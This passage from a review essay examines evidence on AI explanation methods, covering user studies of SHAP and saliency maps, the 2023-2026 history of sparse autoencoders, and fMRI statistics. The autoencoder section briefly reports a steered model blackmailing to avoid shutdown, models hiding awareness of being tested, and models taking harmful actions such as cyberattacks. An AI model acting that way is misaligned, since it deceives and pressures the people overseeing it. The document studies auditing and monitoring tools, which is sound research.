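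The control group also had some access to explanations, through links to an explanation package and a hint for one question that displayed the kind of chart the other groups saw automatically. Its members also spent some of their extra time on code. The experiment therefore compares ready-made charts with information that people had to look for, and does not isolate the effect of explanations. This may still be the more useful comparison for a company deciding whether to show its analysts SHAP charts.

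Familiarity with machine learning or with the tools didn't predict whether people would satisfice. People who had spent more hours with such tools chose the most visually obvious wrong answer slightly less often, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation.

The interactive tools didn't help either, which is more surprising because the What-If Tool lets users change a person's details and see the new prediction, the same check that would expose a misleading SHAP score. Its users still got only 42% of answers right. They rated the mental effort at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for static SHAP charts, and one called the interface "extremely burdensome to navigate". A check that users have to find and run themselves may therefore do little to reveal a method's flaws.

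### Explanations with no information

In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing they didn't know.

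Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. She disliked salad, but the app recommended it for lunch. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and a third received placebo explanations. For instance, the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

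Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. Trust ratings were also similar for real and placebo explanations, and mostly higher than with no explanation. Ten people per group are too few to measure the effect well, and Eiband and colleagues present the results only as a tendency.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security payments. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each, and then took a test without help. During practice, some received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Others received placebo explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person.

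In the test, people who had received useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for the placebo group and 2.9 for those with no explanations. Yet the two groups with explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale in their satisfaction with the AI agent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same team with chess puzzles, also found that useful explanations improved scores but that satisfaction ratings did not reflect the improvement.

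These results make user satisfaction, including the favourable ratings in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, weaker evidence that a method works. However, the placebo group in the Social Security experiment was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations, so the results don't show that any explanation will please people. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the experiment did not test SHAP or any similar method.

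Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but without human participants. They computed SHAP scores for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turn the scores into short written explanations. The same two language models then served as the readers, and in one task they had to estimate how large the forecast's error was.

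| Text shown with the forecast and SHAP scores | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on this task or any of the four others. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. This is plausible, but the increase in confidence for the mismatched text narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

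In the researchers' most worrying result, the language models flagged 30% of forecasts based on corrupted inputs as unreliable when given no written explanation, but only 15% when given one. The explanations accurately described SHAP scores computed from the false inputs, which made bad forecasts sound reasonable. On normal forecasts, the models were right slightly more often with an explanation (98% compared with 95%), which suggests that the text mainly made them more willing to call any forecast reliable. The researchers treat these results as an analogy to human behaviour, not direct evidence of it.

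People can also be misled by explanations that do contain information. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts in law and criminal justice said whether they trusted a model. Those who could see how it worked mostly did not trust it. Others saw only a misleading explanation, which matched the model's outputs but replaced features the experts would object to with correlated ones. These experts tended to trust the model. The experts' trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

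### When saliency maps help

Explanations help people in some experiments, which makes their continued use easier to defend. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence for images, in a review of 68 user studies. Of these, 47 compared performance with saliency maps to performance with no explanation. The maps improved performance in 26 studies, made no difference in 33, and made it worse in 14. These counts overlap because a study could report different results for different measures or conditions.

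The results depended mostly on the task. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the model, such as reliance on a photograph's background. Maps used as feedback during training also helped people learn to distinguish similar categories, such as closely related species. In both cases, people needed to know where in the image the useful information was.

Maps did little for people who had to classify the images themselves. Ordinary photographs were too easy to classify for a map to help much. On difficult images, a map could draw attention to the right place without helping anyone interpret what was there. Doctors reading medical images usually did no better with maps, and neither did specialists looking for mines in sonar images.

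Maps could also make people more willing to agree with the AI, including when it was wrong. In one study, maps helped doctors diagnose a disease in patients who had it, but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. This supports the idea that people take a sensible-looking map as a sign that the AI's answer is correct.

The quality of a map often had little effect on performance. When volunteers estimated people's ages from photographs, for example, they did equally well with normal and distorted maps. If a wrong map leads to the same results as a right one, users can hardly discover the error from their own results.

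Müller's findings are fairly good support for using saliency maps to look for biases, which is one of the reasons developers want them, but they don't support it for every method or every fault. In one study, Grad-CAM helped people recognise that a model relied on an irrelevant feature of the images, while people with integrated gradients did no better than chance. In another, maps helped people give a lower rating to a model that relied on a misleading clue, but not to a model whose weights the researchers had reset to random values. People judged the reset model by its wrong labels and tended to ignore the maps.

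The review set no minimum quality standard for the studies it included. Only about half of them reported statistical tests, and at least 62% relied on laypeople. The counts also don't show how large the effects were.

### Signs that people notice bad explanations

Several experiments found that people do react to absurd explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. Some saw highlights on the animal's eyes, ears and other distinctive features, while others saw them on the background or a nondescript patch of fur. People who saw the senseless highlights significantly underestimated how often the classifier was right.

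The participants noticed that something was wrong but drew a false conclusion from it. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so they could have judged the classifier by its labels alone, and the researchers kept its accuracy the same whichever highlights people saw. Faithful highlights for a model that really did use the background would presumably have lowered people's opinion of it in the same way. People were reacting to implausibility, which would not help them detect an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

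*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding an explanation never increased the trust people reported, and reduced it for the most accurate classifier. People did not trust a classifier that was almost always wrong, whatever the explanation. With a moderately accurate classifier, people's behaviour showed the most distrust when the explanations were random. The finding on reported trust contradicts studies such as *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), in which written, visual and rule-based explanations all raised scores on a trust questionnaire.

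In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. They gave some participants bogus explanations of an AI's prediction, designed to be plausible but not faithful. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition. Most people have intuitions about pop songs, but few have them about the inner workings of a credit model.

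Explanations can also help people who have no way to judge an answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who said they could not solve a problem judged a language model's answers much better when they saw its reasoning, or a summary of it, along with the answer. This is possibly because written reasoning has steps a reader can check, unlike a bar on a SHAP chart. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that give a range of changes that would alter a model's output. People given these explanations relied more on the model when they could see all the features, but not when the researchers hid important ones.

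Some wrong explanations are therefore easier to notice than others. People often catch explanations that clash with what they know, and they can benefit from explanations whose content they can check. They are most likely to be misled when an explanation looks reasonable and only a test of the model would show that it is wrong, as when a SHAP score for an applicant's income has the wrong sign.

### From short experiments to daily work

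Unlike a survey of practitioners, random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the charts or texts people saw. But the experiments were short and had low stakes. Participants in the 2020 survey spent about 44 minutes on an unfamiliar dataset for a $20 gift card. Someone responsible for a bank's credit model might examine a spike at age 38 much more closely, and might have a colleague who remembers how the missing ages were filled in. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a different task, or payment for good performance, could have changed their results.

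The problem could also be worse in daily work, where an analyst looking at her two-hundredth chart of the week may pay less attention than a volunteer who knows researchers are watching. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they can't show whether users eventually discover a method's flaws or just get used to its charts. The experiments also didn't tell participants about a published flaw and check whether they stopped using the method.

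## A case history: sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes close to the missing experiment. Between 2023 and 2026, the researchers who had developed SAEs learned of serious flaws in them, in several cases through their own work, and publicly explained what they would do next.

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons were hard to interpret. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. If x is the list of activations at one point in the network, then

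x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where each f is the direction of one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the current text. Nearly all the a's are zero for any given text.

Researchers use SAEs to try to recover these directions. In 2023, a team at Anthropic and a second team, which hoped to list all of a model's features, trained SAEs on small language models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 2.

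### What the training objective rewards

An SAE turns the activations x into a longer list z and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from it:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns, and σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

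‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

This objective doesn't include the true directions f, because nobody knows them. As a result, an SAE with the wrong features can have a lower loss than one with the right ones. Suppose a language model that reads loan applications has one direction for debt, f₁, and a perpendicular one for credit cards, f₂, both of length 1. Half the applications mention debt without a card, so x = f₁. The other half mention card debt, so x = f₁ + f₂.

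| Features in the SAE | z for other debt | z for card debt | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.5λ |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.21λ |

Both SAEs reconstruct every text's activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which is the one with the wrong second feature. Its "debt" feature also fails to activate when the debt is on a credit card. An auditor who used that feature to search for texts about debt would miss half of them. Researchers call this problem absorption and have documented it in SAEs trained on real language models.

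The reconstruction error can also be more serious than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's activations at one layer, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He suspected that many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although it is far worse.

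Leo Gao, who led the SAE work on GPT-4, largely agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", but guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

### The negative results of early 2025

Several papers critical of SAEs appeared in January and February 2025. In one, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still found features that seemed interpretable. As with probes on a random network, such features may reflect only the words in the texts, so an interpretable feature is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

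Paulo and Belrose trained the same kind of SAE on the same data from different random starting points. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. If SAEs recovered a model's true features, repeated runs should find mostly the same ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes by comparing probes that used a few SAE features with logistic regression on the raw activations. They included conditions where the SAE might be expected to help, such as scarce data, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training examples. According to Chanin, the SAE probes did worse in all three.

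Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering in a benchmark called AxBench. To steer a model, a researcher changes its activations while it runs, for instance by strengthening a feature for formal language to try to get formal replies. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than steering with SAEs. Fine-tuning (training the model further) and a much simpler form of steering were often better too. The simpler method takes the average activations for texts with a concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the difference as the steering direction.

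These papers weakened specific reasons for using SAEs but did not show that SAEs were useless, because unlike probes, fine-tuning and averages, an SAE doesn't require someone to choose the concept first.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, in August 2024. Seven months later, the team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explained that the team had looked for a practical test because nobody could check SAE features against a model's true features. The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something that simpler methods couldn't.

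The team trained probes to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. It used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks, for testing. The researchers expected that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would not pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts, and so would work better on the new ones.

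An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on the new prompts. Probes that used a handful of SAE features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too few conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

SAE features did help the team find one problem in the training data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences. This change slightly favoured the linear probe in the comparison, because the probe might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. The team thought it could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

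Besides this experiment, Smith and colleagues cited the failures in other papers, the known defects of SAEs, and the shortage of tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods as reasons for the decision. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious failures in models, and the team published a second version of Gemma Scope later in 2025.

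Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the comments on the post that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data, so the result revealed little about SAEs in particular. Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe is close to ideal for finding a concept that someone has already labelled. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't explain why successes on other tasks were so rare. Marks also accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features "probably do have a big update to make".

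*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described a broader change. Over the previous year, the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to what it called pragmatic interpretability, which meant working directly on safety problems where it had an advantage and measuring its progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on this change was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

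### The sanity checks of 2026

By 2026, critics had shown that SAEs often performed worse than other methods, but they had not shown how many true features SAEs missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and combined an average of about 20 to make each example. Some directions appeared often and others very rarely. The team then trained four leading types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features.

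They judged the reconstructions by explained variance, which is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. All four types scored about 0.71, which looks fairly good. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%.

The SAEs found almost only the most common directions. Under the team's settings, the most common 9% of directions accounted for nearly 60% of all activity, so an SAE could explain much of the variance while missing almost all the rare ones. TopK's advantage also depended heavily on the artificial data. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of SAE, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. On a real language model, TopK did no better against random baselines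 than the other types.

These baselines resembled the sanity checks for saliency maps. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 activations but kept some parts at or near their random starting values. If the usual tests detected real features, these SAEs should have done much worse than fully trained ones. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
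|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay close to random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions stay random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns stay random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on probing. The editing test checks whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

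In the interpretability test, one language model described each feature after reading the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the closest baseline scored 0.87.

The near-tie is less damaging than it sounds, because the baseline was not very random. Training could move each direction away from its random start until the cosine similarity between the two fell to 0.8 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Within this limit, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start that training preferred. The baseline could also learn which texts should activate each feature, and the interpretability score depends only on those texts. When the activation patterns were random, only about 30% of features had an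 interpretability score above 0.7.

Fully trained SAEs also beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence fits that modest conclusion. A high score on the usual tests does not show that an SAE has found a model's true features, though training usually improves the score.

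In May 2026, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, which he had helped create. He trained four similar SAE variants, each from three random starting points, and found that only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, the top variant changed with the random start, so a researcher who trained each variant once could unknowingly report a chance difference as an improvement.

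Two of the tests, which measure what happens when a researcher removes selected features, had worse problems. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better. On one of them, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions in artificial data also scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Probing was more dependable. A version with 113 datasets gave nearly the same score each time he repeated it, and a similar test on artificial data tracked the true quality of SAEs reasonably well.

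### Anthropic's continued use

Anthropic's interpretability team kept using SAEs despite these criticisms. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for important features that were active in it. They can then use these features to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the model produced the behaviour.

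The practical difficulties Der and colleagues describe come mostly from the amount of output. An SAE processes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations. Many of the features concern grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over each turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages.

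In one example, a model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest features in an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest in the new SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the new SAE's features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But when it used them to pick out the right turn from a set of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features. Both methods are SAEs, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is better than a method that doesn't use an SAE.

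Anthropic researchers were also developing alternatives. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Kantamneni had led the critical study of SAE probes a year earlier. The new method shares a weakness with SAEs, because its training rewards good reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* an improvement to another tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

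On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

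Lindsey attributes the change partly to a growing need for interpretability in current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less about how they reached an answer. Claude and other models had also taken harmful actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and Anthropic wanted to know why. The announcement therefore changes the goal that had made SAEs so attractive, and a failed test alone does not explain the team's decision.

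### SAEs as a source of hypotheses

The best defence of SAEs is that researchers can use them to find hypotheses, perhaps ones nobody expected, and then test these with other methods. The features don't have to be the model's true components for this to be useful. If one lead in twenty is correct and each takes an hour to check, an auditor will need about 20 hours per discovery, which could be well worth it if the discovery is a hidden tendency to deceive.

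People on both sides of the dispute have given this defence some support. Nanda wrote in the discussion of his team's decision that most of the good applications of SAEs were in generating hypotheses and making discoveries. Marks was content to treat SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He argued that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already.

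Work at Anthropic shows why the second step matters. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied features from cross-layer transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active, and both looked alike in the usual descriptions. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. This second feature concerned colour codes in software, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

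The team then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked similar. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature most strongly, which are the usual basis for naming features. It scored 0.355 when also given information about the features' connections and outputs. The team deliberately chose difficult groups, but the result suggests that a feature's name can be a poor guide to what the feature does.

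In an example audit, Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect. The defence worked as intended here, since the method produced several leads and the test eliminated most of them. The test shows that this one feature can cause blackmail, but not that it would be the cause if a model blackmailed someone without interference.

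Anthropic also used SAEs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. Der and colleagues say that researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant SAE features. In the same audit, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

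The defence doesn't cover every use, however. An auditor who finds no feature for deception can't conclude that the model isn't deceptive, because the SAE may have missed it. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% belief that the model has such a feature, and her SAE finds 9% of all features. Finding nothing should lower her belief only to

0.91 / (0.91 + 1) ≈ 48%.

The 9% comes from artificial data, and the rate for a large language model is unknown. But the SAEs in that experiment mostly missed rare features, and a dangerous behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances might well depend on a rare feature.

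SAE features are also harder to defend as monitors than as leads, because linear probes did better at monitoring in Google DeepMind's experiment. A team with labelled examples of the behaviour should at least try a probe. Marks argues that the more important cases are those where such examples are hard to get. For instance, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks the user believes.

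Even for generating hypotheses, SAEs need to do better than the alternatives. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that a model's own neurons, which need no extra training, helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours and steered models about as well as trained methods did. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, so they can study neurons directly. If he is right, much of the original reason for training SAEs disappears.

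### Why some researchers changed course and others did not

Ignorance of the flaws explains little about why specialists kept using SAEs, because many of them had both developed and criticized them. Nanda, for example, helped create Gemma Scope and co-wrote the critical study of SAE probes. Ignorance could still matter among people who apply SAEs in other fields, as Bushnaq suspected in 2024.

The lack of good tests is a better explanation. Developers could keep improving SAEs on benchmarks without knowing whether the features were real, and Chanin's results suggest that some of those improvements were noise. Google DeepMind's team got a clear answer from one project after choosing a task and a simple baseline in advance, even though nobody had agreed on a definition of a true feature.

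SAEs probably also stayed in use partly because other researchers were using them. Gemma Scope made SAEs free to use, and Smith and colleagues describe a large investment by the whole community. But no one has surveyed SAE researchers about why they chose the method. The number of SAE papers per year would not show their reasons either, because it includes critiques.

Incentives are harder to assess. Google DeepMind announced its decision about two months after the first critical papers of 2025. Its researchers said their results were a poor fit for a paper and posted them on the web forum LessWrong. The forum's editors promoted the post partly because it reported negative results. Academic authors have fewer formal routes for such findings. A salaried team whose employer wants working safety tools probably also loses less by dropping a method than a doctoral student whose next three papers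 depend on it, but nobody has measured the difference.

However, some evidence shows that academic publishing rewarded both criticism of SAEs and further development. The 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted AxBench and the critical study of SAE probes, along with a new type of SAE and SAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues proposed a new type of SAE in September 2025 and published their sanity checks five months later.

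Working in industry is not enough to make researchers drop a method. Anthropic's team had a similar need for useful tools and kept using SAEs for more than a year after Google DeepMind's announcement. One plausible reason is that the two teams needed different things. Google DeepMind had tested SAEs as detectors for a known problem, where a probe could replace them, while Anthropic's investigators often began with a strange transcript and no hypothesis. Anthropic had also already trained its SAEs, so looking at the active features took little extra work.

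## How other sciences dropped flawed methods, and reforms proposed here

Google DeepMind and Anthropic responded differently to the same criticism of SAEs, but two teams are too few to show which causes matter in general. Other sciences have also had popular methods with published flaws, and in some, researchers later measured whether practice changed. Publicity should have been enough to end the use of these methods if ignorance was the main cause, but not if incentives or software were.

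### Brain imaging and the dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. A typical scan contains about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal while the person performs a task. With a threshold of p < 0.001, a scan with no real activity should still produce about 130,000 × 0.001 = 130 false positives. A correction for multiple comparisons removes most of these by making each test stricter.

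For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Without correction for multiple comparisons, their analysis found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity. With either of two standard corrections, it found none, even at much looser thresholds. The team presented the result as a conference poster in June 2009, and several blogs soon picked it up, as Scientific American reported.

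Specialists already knew about the problem. In their 2008 paper *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, Poldrack and colleagues told authors to explain how they dealt with multiple tests, and every major software package included a correction. Yet Bennett and colleagues found that 143 of 490 fMRI studies published in five journals that year (29%) used no correction. The team suspected that researchers were afraid of losing real findings along with the false ones. Some researchers corrected only some of their comparisons, depending on the results.

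The practice then became much rarer. Yeung (2018) compared several surveys in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*. Among 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, 41% reported no formal correction. The share was 19% and 6% in two surveys of leading journals in 2010 and 2011, and 4.4% in Yeung's own sample of 388 studies from 2017. The surveys covered different journals, but the first and last both drew on broad searches of PubMed, so differences in sampling are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

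Journal rules probably came too late to explain most of the change. Two journals issued guidelines on thresholds in 2016, and one of them, *NeuroImage: Clinical*, refused to consider papers that drew conclusions from uncorrected results. A more likely reason is that reviewers could easily request a correction, since researchers already had the software and wouldn't need new scans. Nobody has measured how much the salmon study contributed.

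Some researchers continued to use uncorrected thresholds, which Lieberman and Cunningham defended in 2009. They argued that too much caution would hide real effects, while later studies would weed out false ones. Based on a simulation, they recommended a threshold of p < 0.005 for groups of at least 10 or 20 voxels. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) examined 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 that cited this defence. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, but only 30 used a threshold it recommended. Another 44 used a proper correction, and 78 used some other uncorrected threshold, in most cases without explaining the difference. None of the 108 papers with uncorrected thresholds matched all three of the simulation's threshold, voxel size and image smoothing.

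These papers are a small part of the fMRI literature, but they show how people can keep citing a defence of a method when the conditions it set are not met. Citing "Attention is not not Explanation" to support a use the paper never defended is much the same.

### A flaw in the correction itself

Most fMRI researchers test clusters of voxels instead of single ones. They keep every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then check whether any cluster of the remaining voxels is larger than chance would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this procedure on scans of healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million analyses on random groups as if the people had been doing a task, so any effect they found was a false positive.

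The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but with a preliminary threshold of p = 0.01 it was 50% or more, according to *Errata for Cluster failure* (Nichols, NISOx blog, 2016). With a threshold of 0.001, it was much closer to 5%, though usually still above it. The standard formula assumes that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance and that images are equally smooth throughout the brain. Neither is true of real scans, so chance produces larger clusters than the formula predicts.

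Specialists disagreed about whether this was news. Flandin and Friston, in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017), called the failure at lax thresholds "well known". Eklund's group had published similar results years earlier. Discover's *Cluster Failure* suggests that the 2016 paper attracted so much more attention because it appeared in a prominent journal and said that the results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies.

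That number was wrong. It was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature, and Nichols soon replaced it with a rough calculation of how many papers had used the worst setting:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The four fractions are the shares of papers that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, tested clusters, and used a preliminary threshold of 0.01 or laxer. By the same method, about 13,000 papers had used no correction. This older and larger problem had received less press than the exaggerated claim about the newer one.

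Better-informed researchers should have moved to the stricter threshold, especially since a 2014 review had already recommended it. The table shows the share of cluster studies that used a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, by software package. The earlier figures come from counts on the NISOx blog and the later ones from Yeung.

| Software | 2010–2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 74% | 71% |
| AFNI | 26% | 38% |
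| FSL | 21% | 23% |

The choice of software made far more difference than the passage of time. FSL's default was 0.01, and most of its users evidently kept it. The 2017 sample can't show the full effect of the 2016 paper, since many of those studies must have been under way before it appeared. The two samples also came from different sets of journals. Even so, ignorance alone can't easily explain the gap between packages, unless FSL users were much less well informed than SPM users. The SHAP package's default setting determines which of two versions of the Shapley value it computes, and could have a similar influence.

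The software eventually changed, and by 2018 users of all three packages could run permutation tests, which estimate chance by reshuffling the data and don't need the faulty assumptions. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) also answered critics who had called the team's imaginary tasks unrealistic. The team repeated the analyses with two new designs, and the error rates were no lower. Other groups reproduced some of the results using the same public scans and code.

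Both sides in the fMRI dispute accepted that a 5% test should be wrong 5% of the time, so new experiments could settle some of their disagreements. Interpretability researchers have no agreed error rate like this. But fMRI researchers used a lax threshold for years despite agreeing on the error rate, so a shared standard may help critics win an argument without changing what researchers do.

### Candidate genes for depression

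Until the late 2000s, psychiatric geneticists often chose one gene with a plausible link to a disorder and compared people with different versions of it. For depression, a common choice was a gene that helps brain cells reabsorb serotonin, the process that many antidepressants block. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported in *Science* that, among 847 young adults in New Zealand, stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in those with a short version of part of this gene.

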